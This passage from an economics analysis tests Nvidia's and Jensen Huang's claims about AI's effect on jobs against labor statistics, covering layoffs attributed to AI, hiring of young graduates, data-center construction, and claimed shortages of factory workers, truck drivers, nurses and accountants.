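The forecasts don't all measure the same thing. Acemoglu's is for total factor productivity, and output per hour would rise somewhat more if companies also invested in more equipment. But this explains little of the disagreement. If AI took over 30 percent of tasks and saved 30 percent on each, Acemoglu's method would give a gain of 9 percent over ten years, close to Furman's forecast.

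Acemoglu's task estimates now look too low. He relied on studies of early chatbots and older image-recognition systems, while current agents can often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. How much AI saves on each task is less clear, since people still have to check a lot of the work. Productivity growth is already 2.1 percent and would need to rise by only another 0.4 percentage points to meet Furman's forecast.

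Acemoglu also left out the possibility that AI will speed up scientific discovery, which matters much more for the highest forecasts. AI gives a limited gain by taking over existing tasks, but faster research could raise productivity year after year. Carollo and colleagues think AI is already speeding up research, and mention its role in resolving the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. They find little effect on productivity so far but expect large and lasting effects. But a discovery raises output per hour only once a company turns it into a better product or a cheaper way to make one, which can take a decade in medicine.

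## How many jobs has AI removed or created so far?

AI probably hasn't changed the total number of jobs much so far. If it had replaced millions of workers, national productivity, or output per hour worked, would have jumped, and it hasn't. AI could still have removed jobs in a few occupations or made it harder for young people to find their first job, and the data-center boom could have created other jobs.

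### Few layoffs and little hiring

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, according to Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026). Analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also lowered its figures for September and October by a combined 78,000. Unemployment still fell to 4.0 percent because the labor force shrank by about 178,000. The labor force has shrunk by a million over the past year.

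AI doesn't seem to explain November's net loss of 6,000 jobs. The biggest losses were in leisure and hospitality, which cut 31,000 jobs, and few people blame AI for losses in that industry. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) points to high interest rates and inflation. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the report "awesomely strong", arguing that employers can't add many jobs when most people who want one already have one. But employers who are desperate for staff usually have to raise pay, and hourly pay rose by only 3 percent over the year while prices rose by 3.7 percent.

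Employers are laying off very few people, but they aren't hiring many either. First-time claims for unemployment benefits recently fell to 181,000 a week, the lowest since 1969, according to Marketplace's *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (2026). In September, employers hired 5.4 million people, or 3.4 percent of payrolls, and laid off 1.6 million, or 1 percent, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*. Goldman Sachs economists call this a "low-hire, low-fire" market. People who have jobs are fairly safe, while those looking for their first job have a harder time finding work, so a count of layoffs could miss most of AI's effect on employment.

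### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Lichtenberg reports that Goldman counted 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 that employers attributed to AI, or about 5,000 a month. If total layoffs stayed near September's level throughout that period, employers attributed about three in every thousand layoffs to AI.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off employees find new work, keeps a similar count of the job cuts employers announce. Employers cited AI for a record 38,579 cuts in May 2026, about 40 percent of that month's total, but for only 1,265 in October. The count rose to 20,992 in November, or 28 percent of the total, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). That brought the number of cuts attributed to AI to 142,393 for the year so far and 214,218 since 2023.

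The count probably swings because a few large companies can dominate it. Changes in AI's usefulness can't explain a thirtyfold fall between May and October and a recovery within a month. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts in November, their highest monthly total since at least 2012, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*. Procter & Gamble said that month that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. Plans like this can add thousands of cuts to a single month's figure even though the jobs will disappear over several years.

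Companies can exaggerate AI's role when they explain job cuts. A company that hired too many people, or is losing customers, looks better to investors if it says AI has made some of its staff unnecessary. Marc Andreessen, who invests in AI companies, has said that until December 2025 AI was "not actually good enough" to do any of the jobs companies were cutting. His claim is probably too strong for customer support, but it is a reason to doubt many of the announcements made before then.

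AI can also lead to layoffs without doing any of the work of the people laid off. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said in April that the money for those roles was going to AI, whether or not AI was replacing the jobs themselves. A company that lays off staff to pay for chips might truthfully name AI as the reason, but the layoffs would not show what AI can do.

However, companies can reduce staff because of AI without announcing it, by freezing hiring, no longer advertising jobs or not replacing people who leave. Goldman's count includes none of these reductions. Some managers may also prefer to blame the economy to avoid frightening the remaining employees. Challenger and the labor-data company Lightcast want employers' plans to name the work that AI changes, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). Naming that work would at least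 give outsiders something to check.

Challenger said that companies citing AI now include consumer products makers and insurers, and that they tie it to long-term plans for how work gets done, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). This change in November looks meaningful. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts that month, more than in any other month on record.

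Announced job cuts for all reasons are still 41 percent lower than in the first eleven months of 2025. Much of that decline came from government, where cuts fell by 92 percent; without government, the decline is roughly a quarter. The same employers' hiring plans are up 36 percent for the year.

### Jobs that companies never filled

The largest estimate of missing jobs comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI. They estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would if growth had continued at its 2005 to 2019 pace, or about 31.9 million instead of 33.4 million, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say the missing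 workers are "not being hired in the first place."

The timing makes it hard to blame AI for all of this. In April 2023, ChatGPT had been out for only five months, and the Federal Reserve had been raising interest rates for a year. The researchers name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. Their trend is also based on years when the labor force was growing, and it is now shrinking. But a lack of workers can't explain why white-collar employment fell while employers elsewhere added 4.4 million workers.

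Their figures on job advertisements are smaller but more directly tied to AI. In industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of postings was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026. Across the broader economy, it hardly changed. If 20 percent of postings in those industries were normally entry-level, the share would now be between 18.4 and 19.4 percent, a modest reduction in opportunities for beginners.

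RAISE US has some reason to expect a lot of AI disruption, because it exists to help people through it. The group has more than $500 million to spend on education and training, and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, according to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026).

Goldman's own estimate is much lower than the 1.5 million. As of June, Goldman used its model to estimate a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries that AI affects, or 132,000 a year, which is less than 0.1 percent of all payroll jobs. That is about twice the number of layoffs that companies blamed on AI, which suggests that unannounced reductions matter at least as much as announced ones.

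Goldman sees the losses in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some tech jobs. Outside manufacturing, it finds a statistically significant link between higher AI use in an industry and weaker job growth. But some of the heaviest users are tech companies, many of which overhired during the pandemic, so AI may not be the cause.

AI can have opposite effects even within one occupation. Jason Furman wrote in November that about ten people with AI could do much of the analytical work of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, which had roughly 35 staff when he ran it. He was describing what AI can do, not proposing cuts. Casey Mulligan, who also used to work there, said that AI tools he built in two federal offices helped increase demand for economists, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Mulligan's account matches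 what Huang would predict, but Mulligan is assessing tools he built himself.

### Young workers

The best-known evidence that AI is already reducing employment concerns workers aged 22 to 25. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) finds that employment in this age group fell by 16 percent in AI-exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones, while employment of experienced workers stayed stable. The data are monthly records through September 2025 from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. The losses were mostly in occupations where AI automates the work instead of helping people do it.

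A relative decline of 16 percent would appear if employment in exposed occupations stayed the same while employment in other occupations grew by 19 percent, so it doesn't mean that 16 percent of the jobs disappeared.

The 16 percent figure adjusts for changes that affect a whole firm, such as general staff cuts, unrelated to AI, at a company that hired too many people in 2021. The adjustment helps less if high interest rates lead a firm to cancel only its new software projects, because the firm then needs fewer young programmers in particular. But the decline also appears when the researchers leave out technology firms, so cancelled software projects can't be the whole explanation.

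*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among new graduates with the most AI-exposed majors. Their earnings fell by 13 percent, partly because some of them moved into lower-paying industries.

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no clear rise in unemployment in the summer of 2026 among people aged 22 to 25 whose highest qualification is a bachelor's degree and who are no longer studying. They used data from the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey. They also quote Huang's remark that talk of AI reducing jobs is "complete nonsense" alongside warnings from Bill Gates and others.

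Fairlie and Wu chose June, July and August because many graduates start looking for work then, and their unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. They reasoned that 2026 might also be the first year in which companies used AI widely enough for the effect to show. But unemployment among these graduates was no higher than expected from previous summers. It also didn't rise significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without a degree.

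The official unemployment rate leaves out people who want a job but haven't recently looked for one. Including them raised the rate for recent graduates by nearly two percentage points, but Fairlie and Wu again found no significant increase in 2026. They did find some sign that unemployment rose more in occupations that people can do from home. They make no strong claim about what caused these patterns.

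The Yale Budget Lab's 14 October analysis found a similar result for the whole workforce, with no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, EconoTimes reports. It also found no clear link between the spread of AI and changes in the mix of occupations. According to NewsNation's *Has the AI apocalypse arrived?*, an earlier version written with the Brookings Institution found that the share of people in jobs highly exposed to AI was steady and that the unemployed weren't increasingly coming from those jobs.

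### Why these studies disagree

The main reason is that they measure different things. Suppose a graduate can't find a job as a programmer and takes one in a shop. Brynjolfsson and colleagues would count one fewer young programmer, but the household survey would count the graduate as employed. If the graduate returns to university instead, Fairlie and Wu no longer count them at all. The Census result suggests that some graduates are settling for worse-paid work, which wouldn't show up in the unemployment rate.

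The household survey also includes far fewer young graduates than ADP's records. Suppose a quarter of recent graduates would normally work in exposed occupations, AI cuts that employment by 16 percent, and half of the people affected find other jobs. Graduate unemployment would then rise by 2 percentage points. If a survey reached 1,000 graduates each summer and about 7 percent were unemployed, a comparison of two summers would have a margin of error of more than 2 points and could easily miss the increase. ADP's records, however, cover only companies that use its software and don't track people who never get hired.

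Comparing groups can also hide an effect. If AI makes it harder for older graduates to find work too, young graduates won't look any worse next to them. If young graduates take jobs that people without degrees used to get, both groups suffer and the difference between them stays the same. The Yale analysis covers workers of all ages, so job losses among people under 26 in a few occupations barely affect its results.

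The payroll study starts before ChatGPT and ends in September 2025. Fairlie and Wu compare the summer of 2026 with the previous four summers, so if AI had already reduced hiring by 2024 or 2025, their baseline would include part of that decline. But they also have the newest data. If AI were quickly making things worse for graduates, as one might expect from the improvement in the models, 2026 should have been clearly worse than 2025.

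Researchers also disagree about which jobs AI affects. Bick, Blandin and colleagues surveyed workers for *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) and found that exposure scores explain some, but far from all, of the differences in how much people use AI. In most occupations where people use it, fewer than half of workers do. If a study puts many jobs in the wrong group, the exposed and unexposed groups will look more alike than they really are.

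Data on actual AI use doesn't settle the question. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper for the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) sorted 321 occupations by how much people used Anthropic's Claude for the work. They found that real wage growth had declined by 6.7 percent in the high-use occupations, but they found no effect on employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, by contrast, found that employers adjusted mainly through jobs rather than pay. Apollo's effect was largest among low-paid service workers, at 24.3 percent, which is suspicious because pay in those jobs had risen unusually fast during the staff shortages after the pandemic and would have slowed anyway.

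Averages also hide differences within an occupation. In *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations*, Smith (2026) reports that men's employment has grown faster than women's in the jobs most exposed to AI, and that workers without a bachelor's degree account for most of the gap.

AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some exposed occupations, but not enough to noticeably raise graduate unemployment. Huang is wrong to call the idea "complete nonsense", though he is more accurate about the whole job market than those who expected mass unemployment by now.

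### Software engineers and Nvidia's own hiring

Technology companies announced 178,450 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, more than any other industry, Blumenfeld reports. That was up 16 percent from a year earlier, while total cuts across all industries fell. Unemployment among young tech workers has also risen and is now higher than among tech workers overall. Yet Huang's argument should apply well to software, because AI makes many developers much more productive and he believes companies have a backlog of ideas they would like to turn into software.

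These figures don't show that the number of software engineers has fallen. Technology companies also employ salespeople, recruiters and support staff, and a company can cut one team while hiring for another. At the software company that doubled its output per developer, the number of people submitting code seems to have grown by about 50 percent by 2026. Counts of tech layoffs also miss software engineers who work at banks, hospitals and car companies.

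Huang predicted more hiring, which is hard to reconcile with the weak demand for beginners. If AI makes each engineer more valuable and companies have unlimited ideas, they should want junior engineers as well as senior ones. One explanation is that an experienced engineer with AI can now do the work companies used to give beginners. In that case, pay for experienced engineers could hold up while entry-level jobs disappear, and an average for the whole occupation would look healthy for years.

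Nvidia has kept hiring. Its workforce grew 22 percent, from 29,600 in January 2024 to 36,000 a year later, according to its annual reports. But its revenue more than doubled over the same year, from $61 billion to $130 billion, so it had far fewer employees per dollar of sales. Huang's vision of 75,000 employees in ten years' time would require its workforce to grow only about 7 percent a year from January 2025.

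Nvidia is a poor test of what AI does to jobs because it sells the AI hardware that other companies are buying. It would have needed more staff in these years even if its engineers had never used Cursor. A better test would compare companies whose sales grew at the same rate but whose engineers used AI to different degrees.

Some of Nvidia's growth may even be funded by job cuts at other companies. If a bank lays off 100 people and spends the money on AI, part of it goes to Nvidia, which may use it to hire ten engineers. Huang's account of Nvidia and Challenger's remark about money moving from staff to AI would then both be true, but the two companies together would have 90 fewer jobs.

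### Construction and manufacturing jobs

The evidence for Huang's claim about building is much better. Goldman estimates that employment in the kinds of construction data centers need is 319,000 higher than if it had followed the broader construction trend since 2022, up from an estimate of 212,000 in June. The latest estimate is larger than the 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI, but subtracting one from the other wouldn't give the net effect on jobs. The construction figure is an estimate relative to a trend, while the layoff figure counts announcements and leaves out hiring that companies cut without announcing it.

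November's jobs report shows the same boom. Specialty contractors on nonresidential buildings, who include electricians and plumbers, added 8,800 jobs. Construction as a whole added only 8,000, so the rest of the industry shrank slightly. Makers of fabricated metal, computers and electronics added 6,500 jobs, equal to half of manufacturing's total gain.

Some of the people building data centers would otherwise have built something else. In Furman's model, which accounts for this, the effect of data-center spending on unemployment was only about 0.1 percentage points, or about 170,000 people.

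Construction jobs also end when a data center is finished, and running it takes few staff. Crews can move to the next site only as long as companies keep spending on new ones. A hospital that hires more nurses because it treats more patients would create longer-lasting jobs, which is the kind of growth Huang predicts in his main argument.

Nvidia makes far larger claims. Ian Buck, a vice president, said on 1 December 2026 that data centers support more than 5.5 million American jobs and that AI has added one million net new jobs since mid-2023 (Takahashi, 2026, *Nvidia touts data center contributions to the economy*). Estimates of "supported" jobs usually count people who work in data centers, their suppliers' employees, and people such as cooks and hairdressers whose services both groups buy. Many of these people would have jobs anyway. Data centers also run email, online banking and video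 streaming, so most of the 5.5 million jobs may have little to do with AI.

Nvidia's claim of a million net new jobs is more relevant but hard to believe. Burning Glass's figures imply that the American economy added about 3.7 million jobs since April 2023, after subtracting white-collar losses, so AI would have to account for more than a quarter of them. A million is also three times Goldman's estimate for construction, so the other two-thirds would have to come from manufacturing, AI companies and businesses that grew because of AI. Calculating a net figure also requires subtracting the jobs that AI removed, which nobody has measured well.

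Nvidia's executives describe their smaller number in different ways. Buck said that AI factories, Huang's term for data centers, provide more than 300,000 Americans with jobs. On the same day, another vice president, Rev Lebaredian, said that factory construction and other investment are creating about 300,000 manufacturing jobs, according to 권 (2026), in *엔비디아 부사장 "美 제조업 부흥, 인간·기계 협업에 달렸다"*. Building a data center, running it and making its equipment are different jobs that last for different lengths of time. Huang's own figure of "hundreds of thousands", from late August, is vague but plausible if it includes construction.

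### Has electricians' pay doubled?

Huang told No Priors that he was excited to hear electricians' paychecks were doubling. Early in the boom, the median electrician's pay rose about 1 percent, from $61,590 a year in May 2023 to $62,350 in May 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. It is very unlikely to have doubled since then, to almost $125,000, because average hourly pay across the economy rose by only 3 percent in the past year.

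But a paycheck can double even if the hourly rate doesn't. An electrician on $30 an hour earns $1,200 for a 40-hour week. The same electrician earns $2,100 for a 60-hour week on a data-center site that pays time and a half for overtime. A raise of about 14 percent would then double the original paycheck. Huang may well have heard true stories about people like this, but they are working 50 percent more hours for the money.

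High salaries in job advertisements can mislead in another way. SB Energy, which is developing a data center in Piketon, Ohio, advertised for a power-generation project manager at $140,000 to $170,000, Fore reports. That is more than twice the typical household income in the area. But this is a management job, and comparing one new job's salary with local household income does not show how an electrician's pay has changed.

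### How many people would repair the robots?

The robot repair industry Huang predicts can't be tested directly, because the billion robots he envisions don't exist. He compared robots to cars, and the United States has roughly 800,000 car mechanics for about 290 million vehicles, or one for every 360. At that rate, a billion robots would need fewer than 3 million mechanics worldwide.

Robots with many moving joints might need much more maintenance than cars. If one mechanic could look after only 20 of them, a billion robots would create 50 million repair jobs. Huang could then be right that robot repair would be the largest repair industry on the planet. But if each robot did one person's work, there would still be 20 robot workers for every human mechanic.

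The ratio of jobs removed to jobs created can't fall very far, because nobody would buy a robot that needed as much human labor as it saved. The same limit applies to robotaxis. Suppose each one does the work of two drivers and a depot needs one worker for every ten cars. Ten robotaxis then do the work of 20 drivers and create one depot job. Cleaners, remote assistants and people who make the cars would add a few more jobs, but a fleet that needed 20 people for every ten cars would save no labor.

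Huang's repair jobs would therefore make up for only a small part of the work that robots took from people. They would be a clear gain if the robots instead filled jobs that employers couldn't fill, which depends on how real the labor shortages are.

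## Are the labor shortages real?

Most of the shortages Huang describes are much smaller than he and Nvidia say, and some are really problems with pay or working conditions. On No Priors he named factory workers and truck drivers, and agreed when Gil added accountants and nurses. Of the four, nursing comes closest to a lasting shortage. Aging, especially in East Asia, is a better long-run argument for robots than today's American vacancies.

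### How to recognize a shortage

*When Is High Turnover Cheaper?*, a study of trucking by Burks, Kildegaard and colleagues (2023), explains that employers run short of workers when pay is below the level that would balance supply and demand. Suppose factories would hire 1,100 machinists at $25 an hour, but only 1,000 people want the work. If pay rose to $27, more people would apply and factories would want fewer machinists, so there might be 1,050 jobs and 1,050 people to fill them.

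Most labor shortages should end on their own. A shortage can last if the law caps pay, or if new workers take years to train. The economists Kenneth Arrow and William Capron added in 1959 that a shortage can also last if demand keeps growing before supply catches up. Where nothing caps pay, a real shortage should leave many jobs vacant and make pay rise faster than in other jobs that need similar skills. David Blank and George Stigler used relative pay this way to study the supply of engineers in the 1950s.

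Vacancies alone are weak evidence of a labor shortage, because high turnover also produces them. If two companies each have 1,000 positions and take six weeks to fill a vacancy, one that loses all its workers every year will have about 115 positions empty at any time, while one that loses a tenth of them will have about 12. The first company will probably complain of a labor shortage, but it needs to find out why people leave.

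An employer with power over wages can also have vacancies for years without raising pay. Suppose the only hospital in a town employs 100 people at $20 an hour and would have to pay everyone $22 to attract ten more. Its wage bill would rise from $2,000 to $2,420 an hour, so each new employee would cost $42 an hour. If each one's work is worth $30 an hour, the hospital leaves pay at $20 and keeps advertising. A minimum wage of $22 would fill the jobs, because the hospital would have to pay its current employees $22 anyway, and each new one would add only $22 an hour to the wage bill.

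A robot could do the work in any of these cases, but employers could also attract people by improving pay or conditions where those are the problem. Where too few people can get training, the country needs more training places.

Bureau of Labor Statistics pay surveys allow a rough version of Blank and Stigler's test for three of the four occupations. Consumer prices rose about 23 percent over the same five years.

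| | Median pay, May 2019 | Median pay, May 2024 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All occupations | $39,810 | $49,500 | 24% |
| Heavy truck drivers | $45,260 | $57,440 | 27% |
| Registered nurses | $73,300 | $93,600 | 28% |
| Accountants and auditors | $71,550 | $81,680 | 14% |

Truck drivers and nurses did slightly better than the typical worker, which suggests a somewhat tight market. Accountants did much worse.

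### Factory workers

According to 권, Nvidia vice president Rev Lebaredian said on 1 December 2026 that American manufacturing had 3.8 million unfilled jobs and construction had 300,000. The construction figure is right. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job openings levels and rates by industry and region, seasonally adjusted* lists 298,000 construction vacancies in September 2026. But the same table lists only 584,000 in manufacturing, less than a sixth of Lebaredian's number. Factories employ about 12.6 million people, so 3.8 million vacancies would mean that nearly one factory job in four was empty. By the official count, 4.4 percent were empty, about the same share as in the whole economy.

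Lebaredian's number probably comes from the consulting firm Deloitte, which forecast that manufacturers could need as many as 3.8 million additional employees over the decade from 2024 to 2033. Deloitte expected about half of those jobs to be filled, but warned that the other 1.9 million could stay empty if manufacturers didn't find people with the right skills.

Even an industry that isn't growing has to hire a lot of people over ten years, so a large number of openings doesn't by itself show a shortage. The Bureau expects total manufacturing employment to change little between 2024 and 2034, yet its article *Producing the goods of the future* (2026) projects nearly a million openings a year in production occupations, mostly to replace people who retire or change occupation.

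Deloitte's forecasts of unfilled manufacturing jobs have a poor record. *The jobs are here where are the people* predicted that 2.4 million jobs could go unfilled between 2018 and 2028. Deloitte added 2.69 million retirements to 1.96 million jobs from growth, and assumed that 52.7 percent of the total would stay empty because manufacturers in a 2018 survey had failed to fill that share of skilled positions. Eight years later, manufacturing employs about as many people as in 2018, so the growth hasn't happened. Deloitte lowered the forecast to 2.1 million by 2030 in its 2021 study, and later to 1.9 million by 2033. Its method assumes that employers who can't fill jobs will keep offering the same pay and training for ten years.

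Factories are finding it harder to hire than they did a year ago, though. Their vacancies rose by 50 percent between September 2025 and September 2026, compared with 5 percent across the economy. In August, according to Manufacturing Dive, there were 497,000 unemployed manufacturing workers, slightly fewer than the 530,000 vacancies. But the market was much tighter in 2022. *Manufacturing Job Openings Fall*, from the National Association of Manufacturers, gives an average of more than 841,000 vacancies over the year to October 2022.

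Factories are also managing to hire. They have added 117,000 jobs since December 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). The Bureau's *Manufacturing* page shows that they had 474,000 vacancies and hired 289,000 people in March 2026. At that rate, filling a vacancy takes about seven weeks. By the same calculation, it took about six weeks across the whole economy in September.

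The evidence on pay is mixed. FRED's *Average Hourly Earnings of All Employees, Manufacturing* shows a 4.3 percent rise in the year to February 2026, but that average also rises when factories hire more engineers or lose low-paid workers. A Bureau measure that holds the mix of jobs constant shows factory wages rising 3.3 percent in the year to early 2026, down from 3.6 percent in mid-2025. If factory owners were desperate for workers, wage growth would probably have sped up.

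Huang also told No Priors that most employers were having "a very hard time retaining their workers". If so, some of those employers have a problem with pay or conditions. Factory production workers averaged $30.10 an hour in April, while comparable workers across the private sector averaged $32.86 in November. Ordinary raises over those seven months would explain only about a fifth of the gap.

The vacancy figures don't separate occupations, so a serious shortage of machinists or industrial mechanics, whose skills take years to learn, could go unnoticed. For factory workers in general, the figures show that manufacturers have to work harder to hire than last year, but they don't show a shortage anywhere near 3.8 million workers.

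### Truck drivers

The trucking industry has complained of a driver shortage for about forty years. The American Trucking Associations, its main trade group, once forecast a shortage of 174,000 drivers by 2026 if trends continued, according to Talking Logistics' *Truck Driver Shortage* (2019). That would be almost half of the 360,000 vacancies the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted this September in transportation, warehousing and utilities combined. The comparison is imperfect because the 360,000 includes vacancies at warehouses and airlines but leaves out driving jobs at retailers and manufacturers.

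Burks and Monaco (2018), in *Is the U.S. Labor Market for Truck Drivers Broken?*, tested the industry's claim with national data. They found that the market was often tight but worked about as well as any other blue-collar labor market, with people taking up truck driving when it paid better and leaving when it didn't. The Bureau published a version of the study in 2019. The trade group replied that the shortage was mostly limited to long-distance truckload companies, which carry full trailers straight from sender to recipient. These companies employ only about a fifth of tractor-trailer drivers.

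Burks and colleagues agree with the trade group about where the problem is, but they think it is turnover rather than a labor shortage. They used surveys by the trade group and by an association of companies that run their own trucks.

| Type of employer | Average yearly driver turnover |
|---|---|
| Large long-distance truckload companies | 92.7% |
| Small long-distance truckload companies | 77.6% |
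| Companies that run their own trucks | 15.0% |
| Companies that combine several customers' freight (long-distance drivers) | 11.8% |

Huang blames the nights away from home, but some of these employers keep their drivers for years even though all of them send people on long trips. The trade group's chief economist has said that drivers outside the truckload companies generally earn more and get home more often. Truckload drivers work irregular hours and are usually paid by the mile, so a traffic jam or a slow warehouse cuts their earnings. Even in early 2010, when other blue-collar work was very scarce, large truckload companies had turnover of 39 percent.

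These companies could keep more drivers by paying them more or routing trucks past their homes, but both cost money. Burks and colleagues use a model to show that in such a competitive business, the cheapest policy can be to let drivers quit and keep training new ones. They also expect that partly automated trucks could increase turnover, although the industry hopes the trucks will reduce it.

Driver training is too short to explain a decades-long shortage. A course for the license takes six or seven weeks, and one at a Minnesota community college cost $6,000 in 2022. Many people try the job and leave. At one company, only 35 percent of new drivers finished the first year, even though those who did not leave did not have to pay for their training.

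After past forecasts of a driver shortage, the industry has usually adjusted. In 2005, consultants working for the trade group projected that the industry would be 111,000 drivers short by 2014 "in the absence of substantial market adjustments". Truckload companies then raised pay, recruited from groups that had provided few drivers before, and did well financially. Between the low point after the 2008 financial crisis and February 2016, real pay in long-distance general freight rose by 11 percent and employment by 16 percent. Some of the added workers were probably returning to work they had lost in the recession, but the industry could clearly find them.

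Drivers' representatives blame pay. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), whose members own their trucks, says the industry is short of good pay and treatment, according to *Labor Department Analysis Questions Driver Shortage* (Lockridge, 2019). OOIDA's *The Churn* (2025) attributes the turnover to the decline of unions and to decades of stagnant or falling real wages. OOIDA has an interest in arguing this, since its members earn more when trucking is expensive. But Burks and colleagues' figures are consistent with it. Since about 2000, long-distance freight workers have nearly always earned less per hour than workers in home building, a common alternative to trucking.

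The government could still create a shortage by restricting who may drive. In September 2025 the US Department of Transportation announced limits on commercial licenses for many noncitizens, and estimated that about 194,000 drivers would eventually leave the industry as a result. Trucking companies could probably replace them within months if they raised pay enough, but freight would cost more. So far, Huang's example applies to one part of the industry, which can't keep its drivers, but the evidence doesn't show that Americans in general are unwilling to drive trucks.

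### Nurses

Nvidia's account of Huang's Davos talk puts the American nursing shortage at roughly 5 million. That can't be right, because the United States employs only about 3.4 million registered nurses, and filling the gap would mean more than doubling their number. The whole health care and social assistance sector, which also includes doctors, home aides and child care workers, had 1.48 million vacancies in September.

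Huang may have been thinking of a worldwide figure. The World Health Organization estimated that the world was 5.8 million nurses short in 2023 and would be 4.1 million short by 2030. Those estimates are based on how many nurses countries need for adequate care, and many poorer countries couldn't afford to hire that many even if they were available.

The official American projection is much smaller. In 2024 the Health Resources and Services Administration, a federal agency, projected a shortage of about 208,000 full-time registered nurses in 2037, or 6 percent of the number needed. It expected a shortage of 13 percent outside metropolitan areas and 5 percent within them. Such projections have the same weakness as the trucking forecasts. They don't allow for employers raising pay to close the gap.

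The evidence for a real shortage is stronger in nursing than in factory work or trucking. Burks and colleagues cite nursing as an occupation where supply responds slowly because training takes years. Nursing schools are also short of teachers and places for practical training. They turned away more than 65,000 qualified applications in 2023, although some people apply to several schools. A shortage should push up pay, and nurses' pay has risen faster than the typical worker's, but only slightly.

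Hospitals with few local competitors may have held pay down. Elena Prager and Matt Schmitt found in 2021 that after the hospital mergers that reduced local competition most, wages for nurses and pharmacy workers grew 1.7 percentage points a year more slowly than elsewhere. Those hospitals might have had fewer vacancies if they had faced more competition for staff.

Huang also says nurses spend nearly half their time on charts and documentation, and this claim matters more than his count of missing nurses. If he is right, American nurses' paperwork takes as many hours as 1.7 million nurses work. AI would need to take over only about an eighth of that paperwork to free the hours of 208,000 nurses, the officially projected shortage. Time saved in Boston won't relieve a shortage in rural Nebraska, and an hour saved five minutes at a time is less useful than an uninterrupted one. Even so, AI could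 more plausibly make up for the official shortage than for the larger one Huang claims.

### Accountants

Fewer people are becoming accountants. American universities awarded about 55,000 bachelor's and master's degrees in accounting in the 2023–24 academic year, down from almost 80,000 in the mid-2010s, according to the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Many older accountants have also retired or moved to other work. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2022 that more than 300,000 accountants and auditors had left their jobs in two years.

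The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects about 124,000 openings a year for accountants and auditors between 2024 and 2034, more than twice the number of recent accounting graduates. As with factory workers, most of the openings will be to replace people who leave, and some of the replacements will have studied something else.

Median pay for accountants rose by 14 percent in five years, less than prices did, while the typical American worker's pay rose by 24 percent. Accountants' pay should have risen quickly if employers were competing hard for a shrinking supply of them. Low pay growth would help explain why students chose finance or computer science, and it suggests that employers found other ways to manage, such as better software or sending work abroad.

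The requirements for becoming a certified public accountant are also partly to blame for the shortage of accountants. States long required 150 hours of college credit, which usually meant a fifth year of study, for a license that often led to lower pay than a four-year degree in another business subject. Several states have dropped that rule since the start of 2025. Undergraduate enrollment in accounting rose by about 12 percent in the year to spring 2025, so the supply of graduates may recover without AI.

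Demand for accountants may also be rising. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that finance and professional services, which include accounting firms, led the rise in American vacancies in October 2026. If accountants' pay starts rising faster than other people's, Gil's example will be more convincing. For now, the evidence suggests that the profession became less attractive and employers did little about it.

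### Is the United States running out of workers?

The American labor force shrank by a million people over the past year, while the adult population grew by 1.2 million. The number of adults neither working nor looking for work rose by 2.2 million. Part of that rise comes from aging, which Huang says is making shortages worse, and part may come from new population estimates that the Bureau of Labor Statistics adopted in January. But 5.5 million people outside the labor force say they want a job, and 4.5 million part-time workers would prefer full-time work.

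Low immigration has reduced the number of new jobs the country needs. In Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), economist Dean Baker says that, with net immigration near zero, adding 47,000 jobs a month is enough to keep unemployment from rising. Unemployment has fallen from 4.5 to 4.0 percent in a year of weak job growth, so workers are becoming scarcer relative to jobs.

Pay doesn't yet reflect a shortage. Irwin reports that October's vacancy rate of 4.6 percent was the highest since May 2024, but the peak in March 2022 was 7.5 percent. Hourly pay was growing by more than 5 percent a year then, compared with 3 percent now. Prices are rising faster than pay, but they were in 2022 too, so falling real wages don't rule out a tight market. Still, employers who say they can't find people are not raising pay to attract them as they did four years ago.

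Huang's case is stronger in the long run. The Congressional Budget Office expects deaths to exceed births in the United States from around 2030. After that, the population can grow only through immigration.

### Aging and the world's missing workers

Huang's figure of tens of millions of missing workers worldwide appears to have started as a forecast. In March 2025 he told Nvidia's developer conference that the world would be at least 50 million workers short by the end of the decade. He didn't name a source then or at CES.

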